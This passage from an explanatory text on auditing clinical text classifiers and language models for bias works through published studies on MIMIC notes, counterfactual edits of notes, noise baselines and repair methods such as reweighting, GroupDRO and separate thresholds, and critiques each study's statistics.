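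To cluster hospital notes, an auditor could first represent them with a language model such as ClinicalBERT. The clusters might then form around wards, types of note or lengths of stay, some of which could matter. To compare sensitivity between clusters, the auditor should leave the classifier's predictions out of the clustering, because including them could produce groups of only flagged or only unflagged patients.

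Small numbers would limit the search in MIMIC-III too. If a quarter of the patients in the 2018 study were kept for testing, the share Chen and colleagues used, the test set would include about 890 deaths, or 60 per cluster if they were split evenly among 15 clusters. At a sensitivity of 60%, the margin of error in each cluster would be about 12 points, or nearly 19 after the correction. The search could find a severe failure but would miss most moderate ones.

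If the classifier performs poorly on a cluster in fresh data, clinicians can read a sample of the cluster's notes and look for what the patients share. They may not find anything, but Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a hospital can still send new patients who fall into that cluster to a specialist for review.

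## Editing notes to see what the model relies on

A gap between groups does not show its own cause. Clinicians who read the notes of a failing group may come to suspect a phrase or a demographic detail, but to find out whether the prediction depends on it, someone has to change the notes and run the model again. An auditor can work through four tests:

1. Inspect the influential words. In a logistic regression these are the words with the largest coefficients, and for a transformer, software can estimate each word's contribution. The result is only a list of suspects. If two words usually occur together, training may split the weight between them, and both will look unimportant.
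2. Remove a suspected cue. In the first section's invented nursing note, deleting "interpreter" lowered the predicted risk of death from 43% to 35%.
3. Swap a demographic detail, for example "68-year-old White man" for "68-year-old Black man".
4. Change the style but keep the clinical facts. "Refuses pills, claims chest pain" could become "declined pills, reports chest pain".

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank evidence similarly for exam questions with medical images. They treat a cue found by inspection as only a candidate for what the model relies on. The evidence is stronger if an edit changes the model's answers, and strongest if experts also confirm that the edited question still makes medical sense.

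Most published studies remove a cue or swap a demographic detail, but auditors can also change a note's style. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an audit of emergency triage in which stigmatizing language shifted recommendations toward less aggressive care. Auditors can rewrite patients' typed messages in the same way.

### Drinking, smoking and supposed drug use

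*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models infer drug use from other habits. The study used social history sections from MIMIC-III in which annotators had marked each patient's use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs. The models had to classify drug use as current, past or none/unknown. The researchers counted false positives, which were patients with no recorded drug use whom a model labeled as current or past users.

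Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, received instructions but no examples. It made this error for 66.2% of patients whose notes recorded drinking and 28.8% of the others. For smoking, the figures were 61.1% and 29.8%.

Notes on people who drink may differ in other ways too, so the researchers deleted the mentions of alcohol. The error rate for drinkers fell to 55.2%, which shows that the words affected the predictions. But the rate for the other patients was then 25.2%, so 30 of the original 37 points of difference remained, and mentions of alcohol explain only about a fifth of the gap. Deleting the mentions of smoking instead barely lowered the drinkers' error rate, to 64.1%.

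The researchers also tried several prompts. The table shows the share of false positives among patients whose notes recorded drinking. Med42 is a version of Llama with medical training, and Qwen is an open model from Alibaba.

| Prompt | Llama-70B | Med42-70B | Qwen-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three worked examples | 48.3% | 66.9% | 62.8% |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5% | 63.4% | 36.6% |
| Warning not to infer one habit from another | 40.7% | 62.8% | 34.4% |
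| Instruction to reason step by step | 33.8% | 48.3% | 29.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but even then the models gave between 29% and 48% of these patients a false label. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on MIMIC notes cut its rate of false labels from 73.1% to 32.4%. But the study reports only false positives, so a prompt that made a model answer "none" more often would look like an improvement even if the model then missed real drug use.

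Error rates also differed by sex, again among patients whose notes recorded drinking:

| Model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, no examples | 53.7% | 71.2% |
| Llama-70B, three examples | 36.6% | 52.9% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuned | 22.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen-72B, three examples | 68.3% | 60.6% |

Sakib and colleagues conclude that the models use sex as an inappropriate cue, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on alcohol. The percentages fit a sample of 41 women and 104 men, so the first gap of 17 points has a margin of error of about 18 points, and Qwen's gap is in the opposite direction. The researchers also compared different patients without changing the sex stated in any note. Men's notes may contain more hints of drug use, and the researchers could have tested this by replacing "he" with "she".

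### Age, sex and ethnicity in 9,829 admission notes

van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, did make such swaps, on classifiers trained to predict death in hospital and diagnoses at discharge. Admission notes in MIMIC-III usually describe the patient near the beginning in a fairly standard way, so a program could change or add the detail automatically. For sex, it also changed every pronoun. The researchers made a full copy of the 9,829 test notes for each value of each attribute, including every age from 18 to 89 and the marker that MIMIC-III uses for patients over 90.

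They compared three versions of BERT, all fine-tuned on the same notes. BioBERT had previously been trained on biomedical articles. CORe is BioBERT with extra training on clinical notes and case reports, and PubMedBERT was trained on biomedical articles alone. Their AUROCs for predicting death were close, at 0.826, 0.840 and 0.843. The table shows the average predicted risk of death across all test notes.

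| Detail in the note | BioBERT | CORe | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 11.9% | 23.9% | 33.5% |
| Male | 12.1% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| Transgender | 11.7% | 22.9% | 32.6% |
| No ethnicity | 12.0% | 24.3% | 33.3% |
| White | 11.9% | 23.5% | 32.9% |
| African American | 11.6% | 23.9% | 32.9% |
| Hispanic | 11.8% | 23.7% | 33.1% |
| Asian | 11.8% | 23.8% | 33.0% |

The edits changed the average predicted risk of death very little. The largest difference was 1.6 points, between male and transgender patients in CORe. The choice of model made a much larger difference. PubMedBERT's average was almost three times BioBERT's for the same patients. About 11.5% of adult admissions in MIMIC-III ended in death, so only BioBERT's average is realistic.

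In CORe, adding the word "White" lowered the average risk by 0.8 points, twice the largest difference between any two ethnicities. Much of the effect therefore comes from mentioning any ethnicity, and an auditor who compared only notes labeled "African American" with unlabeled notes could mistake it for an effect of being Black.

The average change can also be small when the changes to individual notes are large. If an edit raised the predicted risk by five points for half the patients and lowered it by five for the rest, the average would stay the same. A hospital that repeats this test should record the change for each note and count how many patients cross its threshold.

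The predicted diagnoses showed clearer patterns. In CORe and, less strongly, in BioBERT, the words "African American" lowered the probability of many diagnoses, which could lead staff to overlook illness. In PubMedBERT they raised the probability of hypertension and drug abuse. PubMedBERT had the highest AUROC, so a developer who chose by AUROC would have picked the model most sensitive to sex and ethnicity.

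All three models predicted a lower risk of death for transgender patients. Only seven such patients appeared in the training data, and van Aken and colleagues suspect that the models learned from those patients' relatively young age. If so, the models could underestimate the risk for an older transgender patient.

A predicted risk of death that doesn't change with age is suspicious, because older patients die more often. BioBERT's prediction hardly changed until the marker for patients over 90, while CORe's followed the training data much more closely. The models also seemed to treat ages as unrelated words, and gave 73-year-olds a higher risk of heart rhythm disorders than 74-year-olds.

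### Associations inside ClinicalBERT

Some audits test a language model before anyone has turned it into a classifier. ClinicalBERT learned by filling in missing words, so a researcher can give it a sentence with a gap and get the probability of each candidate word. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) inserted eight combinations of race and sex into 98 sentences from MIMIC-III notes. "Agitated" was less probable in sentences about Black patients, and more probable in those about Hispanic and Asian men, than in the same sentences about White men. "Requested" and "agreed" were also less probable for Black patients.

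Soetan then checked how often each word occurs in real notes on each group. Of 32 significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction to those frequencies. For example, "refused" occurs about twice as often in notes on Black patients as in notes on White patients, but ClinicalBERT gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Soetan concludes that the model mostly generates such associations itself, and that rebalancing the training data would probably not remove them.

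The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. If the model's differences had nothing to do with word frequencies, about 16 of the 32 would conflict with them by chance, and the actual count, 21, is not far from that. The frequencies for small groups also seem to come from very little text. Every rate for Asian patients is a whole multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, which is the rate for a word that appears once in about 2,100 words.

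Even a well-established association in ClinicalBERT may not appear in a classifier built from it. To predict death, a developer adds a final layer that turns ClinicalBERT's numerical representation of a note into one score, then fine-tunes the model on patients' outcomes. The final layer may put almost no weight on the numbers that determine whether ClinicalBERT fills in "agreed" or "refused", and fine-tuning may change those numbers. Fine-tuning can also create associations that no fill-in test would have found. A hospital therefore has to edit whole notes and run them through the classifier it plans to use.

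### General-purpose models on emergency and pain cases

Researchers can easily test many prompted models on the same written cases. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes one of the largest such tests, which Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. Nine models made recommendations for 1,000 emergency cases, each written in 32 versions with the same clinical details but different patient backgrounds. The test produced more than 1.7 million answers.

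The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups.

Much of the same team repeated the test with GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). They gave the model 500 emergency cases that physicians had checked, once with each of 32 labels and once with none. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in every case, regardless of the clinical details. The older GPT-4o had recommended one in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

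In November 2026, Young and Matthews found almost nothing of this kind for race and sex. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, from small commercial models such as GPT-4.1 mini to Beam, a large open model released the month before. The main test used 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public collection written by a clinician. In each case, the model rates the patient's pain and decides whether to offer an opioid. The researchers stated the patient's race and sex outright in one version and conveyed them through a first name and pronouns in another. They then compared the answers for each patient with those for a White man in the same case.

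The researchers made 1,386 comparisons, including those on six cases they had prepared themselves, and none remained significant after correction across the whole study. When they corrected within each model instead, six differences remained, and in each a Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioid offers than the White man. The largest difference in pain rating on Q-Pain was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids is less precise, and for some models it can't rule out gaps of up to 16 percentage points. The models differed much more from one another, with the share of answers that gave the White man a high dose ranging from 6% to 93%.

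The two sets of results are compatible because the strongest effects Omar's team found involved sexual orientation, gender identity and income, which the pain study did not vary. Young and Matthews also cite a triage audit in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. A hospital that tests only race and sex could therefore miss the labels that affect the model most.

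A patient's sex can still matter in other tasks. In *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), the same researchers used MIMIC-IV records to make 9,346 pairs of emergency cases, each pair containing a female and a male version of the same case. Five models rated the cases on a five-level urgency scale. The share of pairs with different ratings ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

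The direction of these differences was more informative than their number. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as it gave it to the man. Nemotron changed its answer far more often, but its ratio was 0.92, close to even. An unstable model could produce a pattern like Nemotron's even if sex had very little influence on its answers.

The result also depended on which words the researchers edited. When they changed only the stated sex and kept the name, DeepSeek still favored men, with a ratio of 1.57. But the ratio for Gemini-3-Flash fell from 1.34 to 1.00, so a test that left the names unchanged would have missed that model's bias.

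### A worked test with a noise baseline

Prompted models can give different answers to the same question, because they choose words partly at random. An auditor has to know how often this happens before attributing a changed answer to an edit. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls this rate the instability floor and measures it by running 16 invented cases up to ten times each without changing anything. The paper's main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 8.7% of pairs of runs, and the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models.

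Suppose a model flags a certain patient in 30% of runs on the original note and in 20% of runs after an edit. The chance that two runs disagree is then:

- 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 42% if both use the original note
- 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 32% if both use the edited note
- 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 38% if one uses each version

The edit has cut the chance of a flag by a third, yet the two versions disagree less often than two runs on the original do. In general,

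flip rate = average of the two floors + (change in probability)².

The flip rate is the share of answers that change after the edit. Here it is 37% + 0.10², or 38%. Because the formula squares the effect, even a serious effect adds little to it.

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 400 notes that describe White patients. It runs the model twice on each original note, then changes "White" to "Black" and runs the model once on the edited note.

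| | Result |
|---|---|
| Original notes flagged, first run | 120 |
| Answers that differ between the two runs of the original | 32 (8%) |
| Answers that differ between the first run and the edited note | 36 (9%) |
| Flag lost after the edit | 27 |
| Flag gained after the edit | 9 |
| Edited notes flagged | 102 |

The flip rate is only one point above the floor, but the edit removed 27 flags and added 9, a net loss of 18, or 15% of the original 120. If the edit had no effect, lost and gained flags should be about equally common, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 250 tests. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the direction of the changes, although this test can miss effects that go in opposite directions on different patients and cancel out.

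An auditor can reduce the noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. This removed all disagreement in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer, but not in a model they reached over the internet. Taking the majority answer from five runs lowered the noise floor for their main model by 39%. But if the hospital will use single answers at the normal temperature, it should test the model that way too.

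A fine-tuned classifier normally gives the same note the same score every time, but any change of wording may still change the score, as adding "White" did with CORe. The auditor therefore needs to compare the edit being tested with a control edit, such as writing "patient" for "pt". The same precaution applies to studies such as *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which turns off random word choice and compares each case with and without one added phrase about the patient's background.

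### What an edit test can get wrong

Editing some attributes should change the prediction. BioBERT lowered the probability of urinary tract disorders for men, which is medically reasonable because women get more urinary infections. Before the test, clinicians should write down which predictions ought to change and in which direction. *DeVisE* (2025) alters vital signs as well as age, sex and ethnicity in intensive care notes from MIMIC-IV, and a model would fail if its prediction stayed the same after a dangerous change in blood pressure.

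Extracting facts from text avoids most of this difficulty, because a sentence about lacking transport means the same thing whoever the patient is. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, researchers added words for race or gender to invented sentences about social circumstances. The label differed between the original and edited sentences in 14.3% of pairs for a fine-tuned Flan-T5 model and 21.5% for ChatGPT. There is no medical reason for any of these changes, though some may be reactions to the extra words rather than to race or gender.

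Edits can also produce notes that no clinician would write. Changing "woman" to "man" in a note about a pregnancy creates a contradiction, and the model's response to it is little evidence of how the model handles notes about real men. Young and Matthews left out obstetric cases and a further 22 sex-linked ones for this reason. Less obvious mistakes are harder to avoid. When experts reviewed 150 of the edited answer choices in *MedQA-MM*, they judged 142 medically valid, so about one in 20 was not. A hospital should have clinicians read a sample of its edited notes before it trusts the result.

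A model can pass because the test leaves its answers little or no room to change. In a pilot for the pain study, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time, so swapping the patient's race could not change it. In the main study, nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered the White man an opioid in at least 95% of answers, so they could hardly have offered one more often to anyone else.

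The most serious limit of a swap is that it changes only the words the auditor thought of. The rest of the note can still reveal the patient's group, as Adam and colleagues showed by predicting race from notes with every explicit mention removed. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the model used only the phrase "will monitor closely", so changing the stated group in every note would not change any predictions, while deleting the phrase would remove all 1,290 flags.

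## Repairing the model and what each repair costs

An edit test can show that a classifier relies on a phrase such as "will monitor closely", but the developer still has to repair the classifier. Each repair helps only with certain causes of failure.

| Cause of the failure | Repair to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Few patients have the outcome, so the model rarely flags anyone | A lower threshold | More false alarms |
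| A phrase predicts the outcome only on some wards | More weight for the group it fails, or training notes without the phrase | Some accuracy in the larger group |
| The training data include few patients from the group | Notes on more such patients | Time and money |
| The notes leave out what determines the outcome | Laboratory results or other new information | More data to collect |
| The same score means different risks in different groups | Separate calibration or thresholds | The hospital must know each patient's group |
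| The recorded outcome is wrong more often for one group | New labels | Clinicians' time |

Retraining can't correct wrong labels, because training treats the labels as the truth.

### Weights for groups and classes

A developer can multiply each patient's error by a weight, usually larger for smaller groups, or sample patients from small groups more often during training.

In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the model that uses only the phrase is wrong for 5.5% of group A and 11.5% of group B. The model that uses only the real sign of illness is wrong for 6.5% of each. When every patient counts equally, the phrase model has the lower error, 6.1%. When the two groups count equally, the phrase model's error rises to 8.5%, and the sign model has the lower error. The sign model is better whenever group B makes up more than a sixth of the total weight.

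Group A pays for the repair, because the sign model misses 90 more of its ill patients.

Giving ill patients more weight than healthy ones would not help here. The two models raise the same number of false alarms, and the phrase model finds more ill patients overall, so it scores better whatever the weight.

Yang and colleagues found the same problem in a set of chest X-rays in which the label was correlated with another attribute. They hid the attribute from the training methods, so weighting could balance only the labels. Weighting raised balanced accuracy from 50.0% to 90.3%, but raised worst-group accuracy only from 0.0% to 0.3%.

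### A shifted threshold on MIMICNotes

On MIMICNotes, models with standard training identified few of the patients who died. The main difficulty is that deaths are rare, so balancing the two outcomes should help. The table shows how several methods performed without information about patients' sex. Precision is for patients flagged as likely to die, and calibration error is in percentage points.

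| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Precision | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 91.1% | 24.2% | 60.3% | 2.2 | 0.852 |
| Mild class weights (square root) | 90.3% | 35.7% | 51.3% | 3.7 | 0.852 |
| Full class weights | 82.7% | 65.5% | 31.7% | 15.9 | 0.852 |
| GroupDRO | 83.2% | 62.6% | 33.7% | 13.8 | 0.851 |
| Balanced softmax | 76.9% | 73.1% | 26.5% | 23.5 | 0.854 |
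| Last layer retrained (CRT) | 77.8% | 73.1% | 26.7% | 23.0 | 0.843 |
| Last layer retrained (DFR) | 69.2% | 67.3% | 21.0% | 38.4 | 0.810 |

Balanced softmax has much higher worst-group accuracy than standard training, mainly because it flags many more patients. Its AUROC is almost the same, so it ranks patients no better.

The method builds the rarity of deaths into the training formula and leaves it out when the model makes predictions. The resulting score is roughly the risk a patient would have if half of all patients died. For a patient with a real risk *p*,

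new odds = [p / (1 − p)] × (number of survivors / number of deaths).

With nine survivors for each death, a real risk of 10% becomes a score of 50%, and a real risk of 30% becomes 79%. A threshold of 50% on the new score therefore flags about the same patients as a threshold of 10% on a well-calibrated standard model. The hospital could instead lower the standard model's threshold without retraining, and it would keep probabilities that doctors can quote to families.

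A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the scores of patients who died and patients who survived follow two bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.852 could correctly classify 77% of each group at the right threshold. The published figures imply that balanced softmax correctly classified about 76% of the patients who died and 77% of the survivors.

Under standard training, about 60 of every 100 flagged patients die and the other 40 are false alarms. With balanced softmax, only about 26 of every 100 die. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 98 die, standard training flags about 43 and finds 26 of the deaths, while balanced softmax flags about 283 and finds 75. Balanced softmax therefore adds about four false alarms for each additional death it finds. That may be acceptable if a flag means an extra visit from a nurse, and too many if it means a transfer to intensive care.

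Worst-group accuracy was a poor guide to how well other methods in the benchmark ranked cases, too. One of them, LDAM, had an AUROC of 0.849 but a worst-group accuracy of 5.3%.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a neural network combines the features that earlier layers extract into a score. If those features include real signs of illness, but the last layer gives too much weight to a shortcut, the developer can freeze the rest of the network and retrain only the last layer on balanced data. This takes much less computation than training a new model.

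Yang and colleagues tested the idea across their benchmark, which consists mostly of images. On datasets where the main problem was a spurious correlation, balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing the earlier layers lowered it by 0.3 points. On datasets where some attributes were rare, balancing the last layer did not improve accuracy, while balancing the earlier layers raised it by 1.1 points. Neither helped with attributes that were missing from the training data. A model trained on few notes about patients who needed an interpreter may lack the features to assess them, and balancing the last layer can't add those features.

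Both versions of this repair made the ranking worse on MIMICNotes. CRT, which retrains the last layer with equal numbers from each class, made it only slightly worse. DFR made it worse than CRT did, probably because DFR retrains on a smaller set of patients. Of every 100 patients DFR flagged, 79 were false alarms.

### Choosing which version to keep

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep one. In the earlier comparison on MIMICNotes, choosing the version by overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 19.9 points. Choosing by the lower of two accuracies, one for patients who died and one for patients who survived, lowered it by an average of 0.1 points. Across six datasets, the average losses were 15.0 and 1.8 points, respectively.

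The better rule has almost no downside, but it too probably helps partly because it favors versions that happen to give higher scores and so flag more patients at the 50% threshold. A hospital that plans to set its own threshold should first choose one for each version using validation patients, then compare the versions' errors at those thresholds.

### Group distributionally robust optimization

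A developer who uses fixed weights has to choose them in advance. Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) adjusts them during training, with the aim of making the worst group's error as small as possible:

min over θ of [ max over g of E( ℓ(y, f_θ(x)) | group g ) ].

θ stands for the model's parameters and f_θ(x) for its prediction. The loss ℓ measures how far the predicted probability is from the outcome *y*, and E is the average over patients in group *g*. In the 10,000-patient example, with the error rate as the loss, the worst group's error rate is 11.5% for the phrase model and 6.5% for the sign model, so this objective selects the sign model.

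Each group *k* has a weight λ_k, and the weights add up to 1. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Increase the weights of groups with a high average loss: λ_k ← λ_k × exp(η ℓ_k) / Σ_j λ_j × exp(η ℓ_j).
2. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss: θ ← θ − α ∇_θ Σ_k λ_k ℓ_k.

The constants η and α set the size of the steps, and ∇_θ gives the direction in which the weighted loss rises fastest. Suppose two groups each start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 0.6. With η = 1, their weights become 0.40 and 0.60 after one step. If the losses stay the same, the weights become 0.31 and 0.69 after the second step.

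A high loss for a group does not always mean that the model serves that group badly. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, studied hospital patients at Stanford, where 0.69% of those aged 18 to 29 and 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89 died in hospital. A model that gave every patient the average risk for their age group would have a loss of about 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older. GroupDRO would put more weight on the older group, even though the model fails equally in both groups to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

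The researchers tried to correct for this by subtracting each group's baseline loss, or by using AUROC instead of loss to set the weights. When patients were grouped by age, using AUROC harmed performance most and subtracting baseline loss harmed it least, but neither generally improved on standard training.

### Few gains over standard training

Besides GroupDRO, Pfohl and colleagues tried training a separate model for each group, balancing the groups during training, and choosing models by their worst group's loss or AUROC. They predicted death, long stays and readmission for 212,140 Stanford patients, and death in intensive care for patients in MIMIC-III and in a database covering many US hospitals. The models used structured records, not the text of notes.

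In both intensive care databases, standard training on all patients did best overall and for every group the researchers examined, including the worst-performing one. The Stanford data had a few exceptions. Balancing the groups improved calibration for Black patients when the task was predicting death, and training a separate model for each group improved calibration for patients under 45. Choosing the model by its AUROC for the worst group raised AUROC for women by 0.007 but made overall calibration worse.

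These results are compatible with the large gains on MIMICNotes because the two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues counted correct answers at a threshold of 50%, so a method could score higher by flagging more patients. Pfohl and colleagues used AUROC, loss and calibration, none of which improves just because a model flags more patients. Both studies suggest that reweighting the same records rarely helps a model distinguish patients who will die from patients who won't.

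The comparison has limits. The models were large, most of the datasets were big, and the researchers grouped patients by one attribute at a time. A hospital with a small dataset, or with a shortcut that fails one group completely, might gain more. Some groups were also too small for the researchers to detect a modest improvement.

### More patients, or more information about them

If standard training is hard to beat on the same data, the remaining option is better data. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting either data from more patients in the group or new information that makes the outcome easier to predict. The group's error curve, described earlier, can help in choosing between them.

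In the phrase example, 800 more patients from group B would be enough, bringing the group to 1,800. Above that number, the sign model has the lower error even when every patient counts equally. Reweighting the original 1,000 patients leads to the same choice between these two models, but notes from new patients also give the classifier more ways of describing the illness to learn from.

The source of the new notes matters because more notes from the same wards can strengthen the model's reliance on a shortcut, and data from other hospitals can make results worse.

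### Why deleting race words fails

Deleting words to hide patients' race from a model is simple, but Adam and colleagues showed that the remaining text still reveals race and that a model trained on it can still reproduce biased treatment decisions.

A longer list of forbidden words would also remove medical facts. Removing "sickle", "asthma" or "anuric" (producing no urine), which all predicted race in the researchers' data, would leave the model with less information about sick patients of every race. The researchers add that standard adversarial training, which trains a model to keep a second model from detecting race, does not reliably remove bias either.

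Race words may also be unrelated to the failure, as with the phrase model. Deleting the phrase itself before retraining would force that model to use the real sign.

Deletion makes most sense for a cue that takes a few fixed forms and has no clinical meaning for the task, such as a ward's standard footer. Even then, the developer has to retrain the model and repeat the edit test, because the retrained model may rely on another expression instead. The hospital should also keep patients' race in a separate table, since it needs that data to compare groups.

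### Rewriting notes in another caregiver's style

A writing style is harder to delete than a phrase. Patients with certain conditions often see the same few doctors and nurses, so a classifier can learn to recognize the writer instead of the illness. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, tried to break this link by training on versions of each note as other caregivers might have written it. If every patient appears in every style, style no longer predicts the label. Training minimizes the average loss over *N* notes and *K* caregivers:

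(1 / NK) × Σ_i Σ_c ℓ(h(x_i(c)), y_i),

where *h* is the classifier and x_i(c) is note *i* as caregiver *c* would have written it.

Weighting the notes could in principle achieve the same thing. Each note would get the weight P(y) × P(c) / P(y, c), which is large for rare combinations of label and caregiver. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 notes describe ill patients and that one nurse wrote 500 of the notes. If label and nurse were unrelated, about 50 of her notes would describe ill patients. If only five do, each gets a weight of 10, which also magnifies any oddity in those five patients. Rewriting avoids this problem if the rewritten notes are realistic.

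Careless rewriting adds false information. If one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, a program that rewrites notes in that caregiver's style may add false blood pressure values for other patients. Feder and colleagues therefore matched patients with similar medications and laboratory results before comparing caregivers.

For the hospital notes, their main method changed numerical representations instead of the text. It took a patient's earlier progress note and looked for a similar patient with the same first caregiver but a different author for the discharge summary. It then added the change between the similar patient's two notes to the first patient's progress note:

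x_i(c) = x_i,earlier + (x_j − x_j,earlier).

The researchers trained models on MIMIC-III to find medical conditions in notes and tested them on a public collection that stood in for an outside hospital. On that collection, the method raised precision by more than 7 points and recall (sensitivity) by more than 8 compared with standard training. Class-and-caregiver weights and GroupDRO also helped, but less. The method did not improve results on MIMIC-III itself, so a developer who tested only on that data would have seen no reason to use it.

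The method assumes that the matching data capture everything that affects both who writes a note and what it contains. If a senior doctor takes over whenever a patient looks sicker than the measurements indicate, part of what looks like the doctor's style reflects the patient's illness. The study measured performance at another site, but a gain there doesn't guarantee a gain for the worst-served patients.

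### Facts that go missing in the rewriting

A developer can also ask a language model to rewrite the text directly. In *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that such rewriting often changes medical facts. In an invented pneumonia case, a model asked to change only the writing style turned "fever" into "high fever" and dropped two of the three drugs from the discharge list.

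Their remedy uses a small medical language model to mark terms such as symptoms and diseases, then instructs a general model to keep those terms and rephrase the rest. The table compares three approaches on 300 notes and gives added terms as a percentage of the number of terms in the original notes.

| Rewriting method | Medical terms kept | Medical terms added |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request to rephrase | 51% | 59% |
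| Request to change only the style | 47% | 62% |
| Marked terms protected | 79% | 33% |

Some of these changes are harmless synonyms. When Cho and colleagues counted medical concepts instead of words, the style prompt and their method kept nearly the same share, 72% and 73%. Their method still added fewer new concepts, 26% compared with 38%.

They also give a formula for the share of important terms that the rewriting will damage:

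damage ≤ r × ε + (1 − r) × p.

Here *r* is the share of important terms that the small model marks, ε is the chance that the general model changes a marked term anyway, and *p* is the chance that it changes an unmarked one. If *r* is 80%, ε is 10% and *p* is 50%, the rewriting damages at most 18% of the terms. That is much better than the 50% expected without marking, but still a lot for a training set.

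The effect on predictions was modest. For a BERT model tested on MIMIC-III, training with the protected notes raised accuracy from 72.1% to 75.7% for readmission and from 89.7% to 92.9% for death. The standard errors for death were 3 to 4 points, so that difference could be chance. The main results cover all patients together, so they don't show whether rewriting helps a group that the original model failed. The finding about lost facts doesn't count directly against the gains that Feder and colleagues reported on hospital notes, because their method changed numerical representations without generating text.

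Before training on rewritten notes, a developer should have clinicians compare a sample of them with the originals. After training, the developer should check that the model's sensitivity has risen in the group that needed the repair.

### Separate thresholds for gender-expansive patients

A hospital can also change the threshold for one group without changing the model. Xue and colleagues did this with a model that detects stigmatizing language in MIMIC-IV notes and is meant for checking documentation. With a 50% threshold for everyone, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of acceptable notes for gender-expansive patients than for other patients. The researchers searched for the pair of thresholds that made these shares most similar while keeping accuracy high.

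The gap in false-alarm rates fell from 15.8 to 6.7 percentage points, and accuracy rose slightly, from 82.8% to 83.4%. This sounds like a repair without a cost, but the test set had only 151 notes. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, gender-expansive patients | 7 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| False alarms, other patients | 6 of 59 | 7 of 59 |
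| Precision, gender-expansive patients | 83% | 88% |
| Precision, other patients | 74% | 70% |

The whole improvement comes from two fewer false alarms in one group and one more false alarm in the other. The gap in precision between the groups appears to have doubled, from 9 to 18 points. Some trade-off like this is unavoidable because stigmatizing language was much more common in notes on gender-expansive patients.

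The researchers also chose the thresholds using the model's predictions on its own training notes. Models tend to be overconfident on notes they were trained on, so these thresholds may work poorly on new notes. A separate validation set would be safer, but it would need many more notes than this study had.

### Whether the model should know the patient's group

Separate thresholds work only if the hospital knows each new patient's group. Reweighting and GroupDRO need this information for past patients only.

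The main argument for including group membership in the model is that it would improve calibration. In the example of 10,000 patients, the phrase model assigns a risk of 1.8% to everyone without the phrase, although the actual rate is 1.2% in group A and 7.6% in group B. Including group membership would correct the average risk for each group, but it would not identify which 70 of the 925 group B patients without the phrase are ill.

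Leaving out the field for a patient's group also doesn't remove that information from the notes. Including the field at least lets the hospital see and test how the model uses the information. There are often medical reasons to include age and sex.

But separate thresholds mean that two patients with identical notes and identical scores can receive different care because their group labels differ. Those labels may be missing or wrong, and patients may not want to disclose them. Xue and colleagues used a search and manual review to identify gender-expansive patients, which a hospital could hardly repeat for every admission.

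Using group membership as an input can also make biased labels more harmful. In a simulation by Adam and colleagues, the model reproduced only about a third of the bias in past decisions, but it could have reproduced more if race had been an input.

Pfohl and colleagues found that training a separate model for each group, which uses group membership as fully as possible, rarely improved on one model for everyone. This weakens the practical case for using race in predictions. A hospital can reasonably include age and sex where clinicians can explain why they matter, and use race to weight past patients and audit the results. It should add race to the prediction only if a calibration gap persists in a large sample, the labels are sound and better clinical information can't close the gap.

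## Testing at other hospitals and in later years

A developer normally tests a repaired classifier on patients from the same hospital, chosen at random and kept out of training. The same nurses wrote those patients' notes in the same templates, so a shortcut that works throughout the hospital also works on the test.

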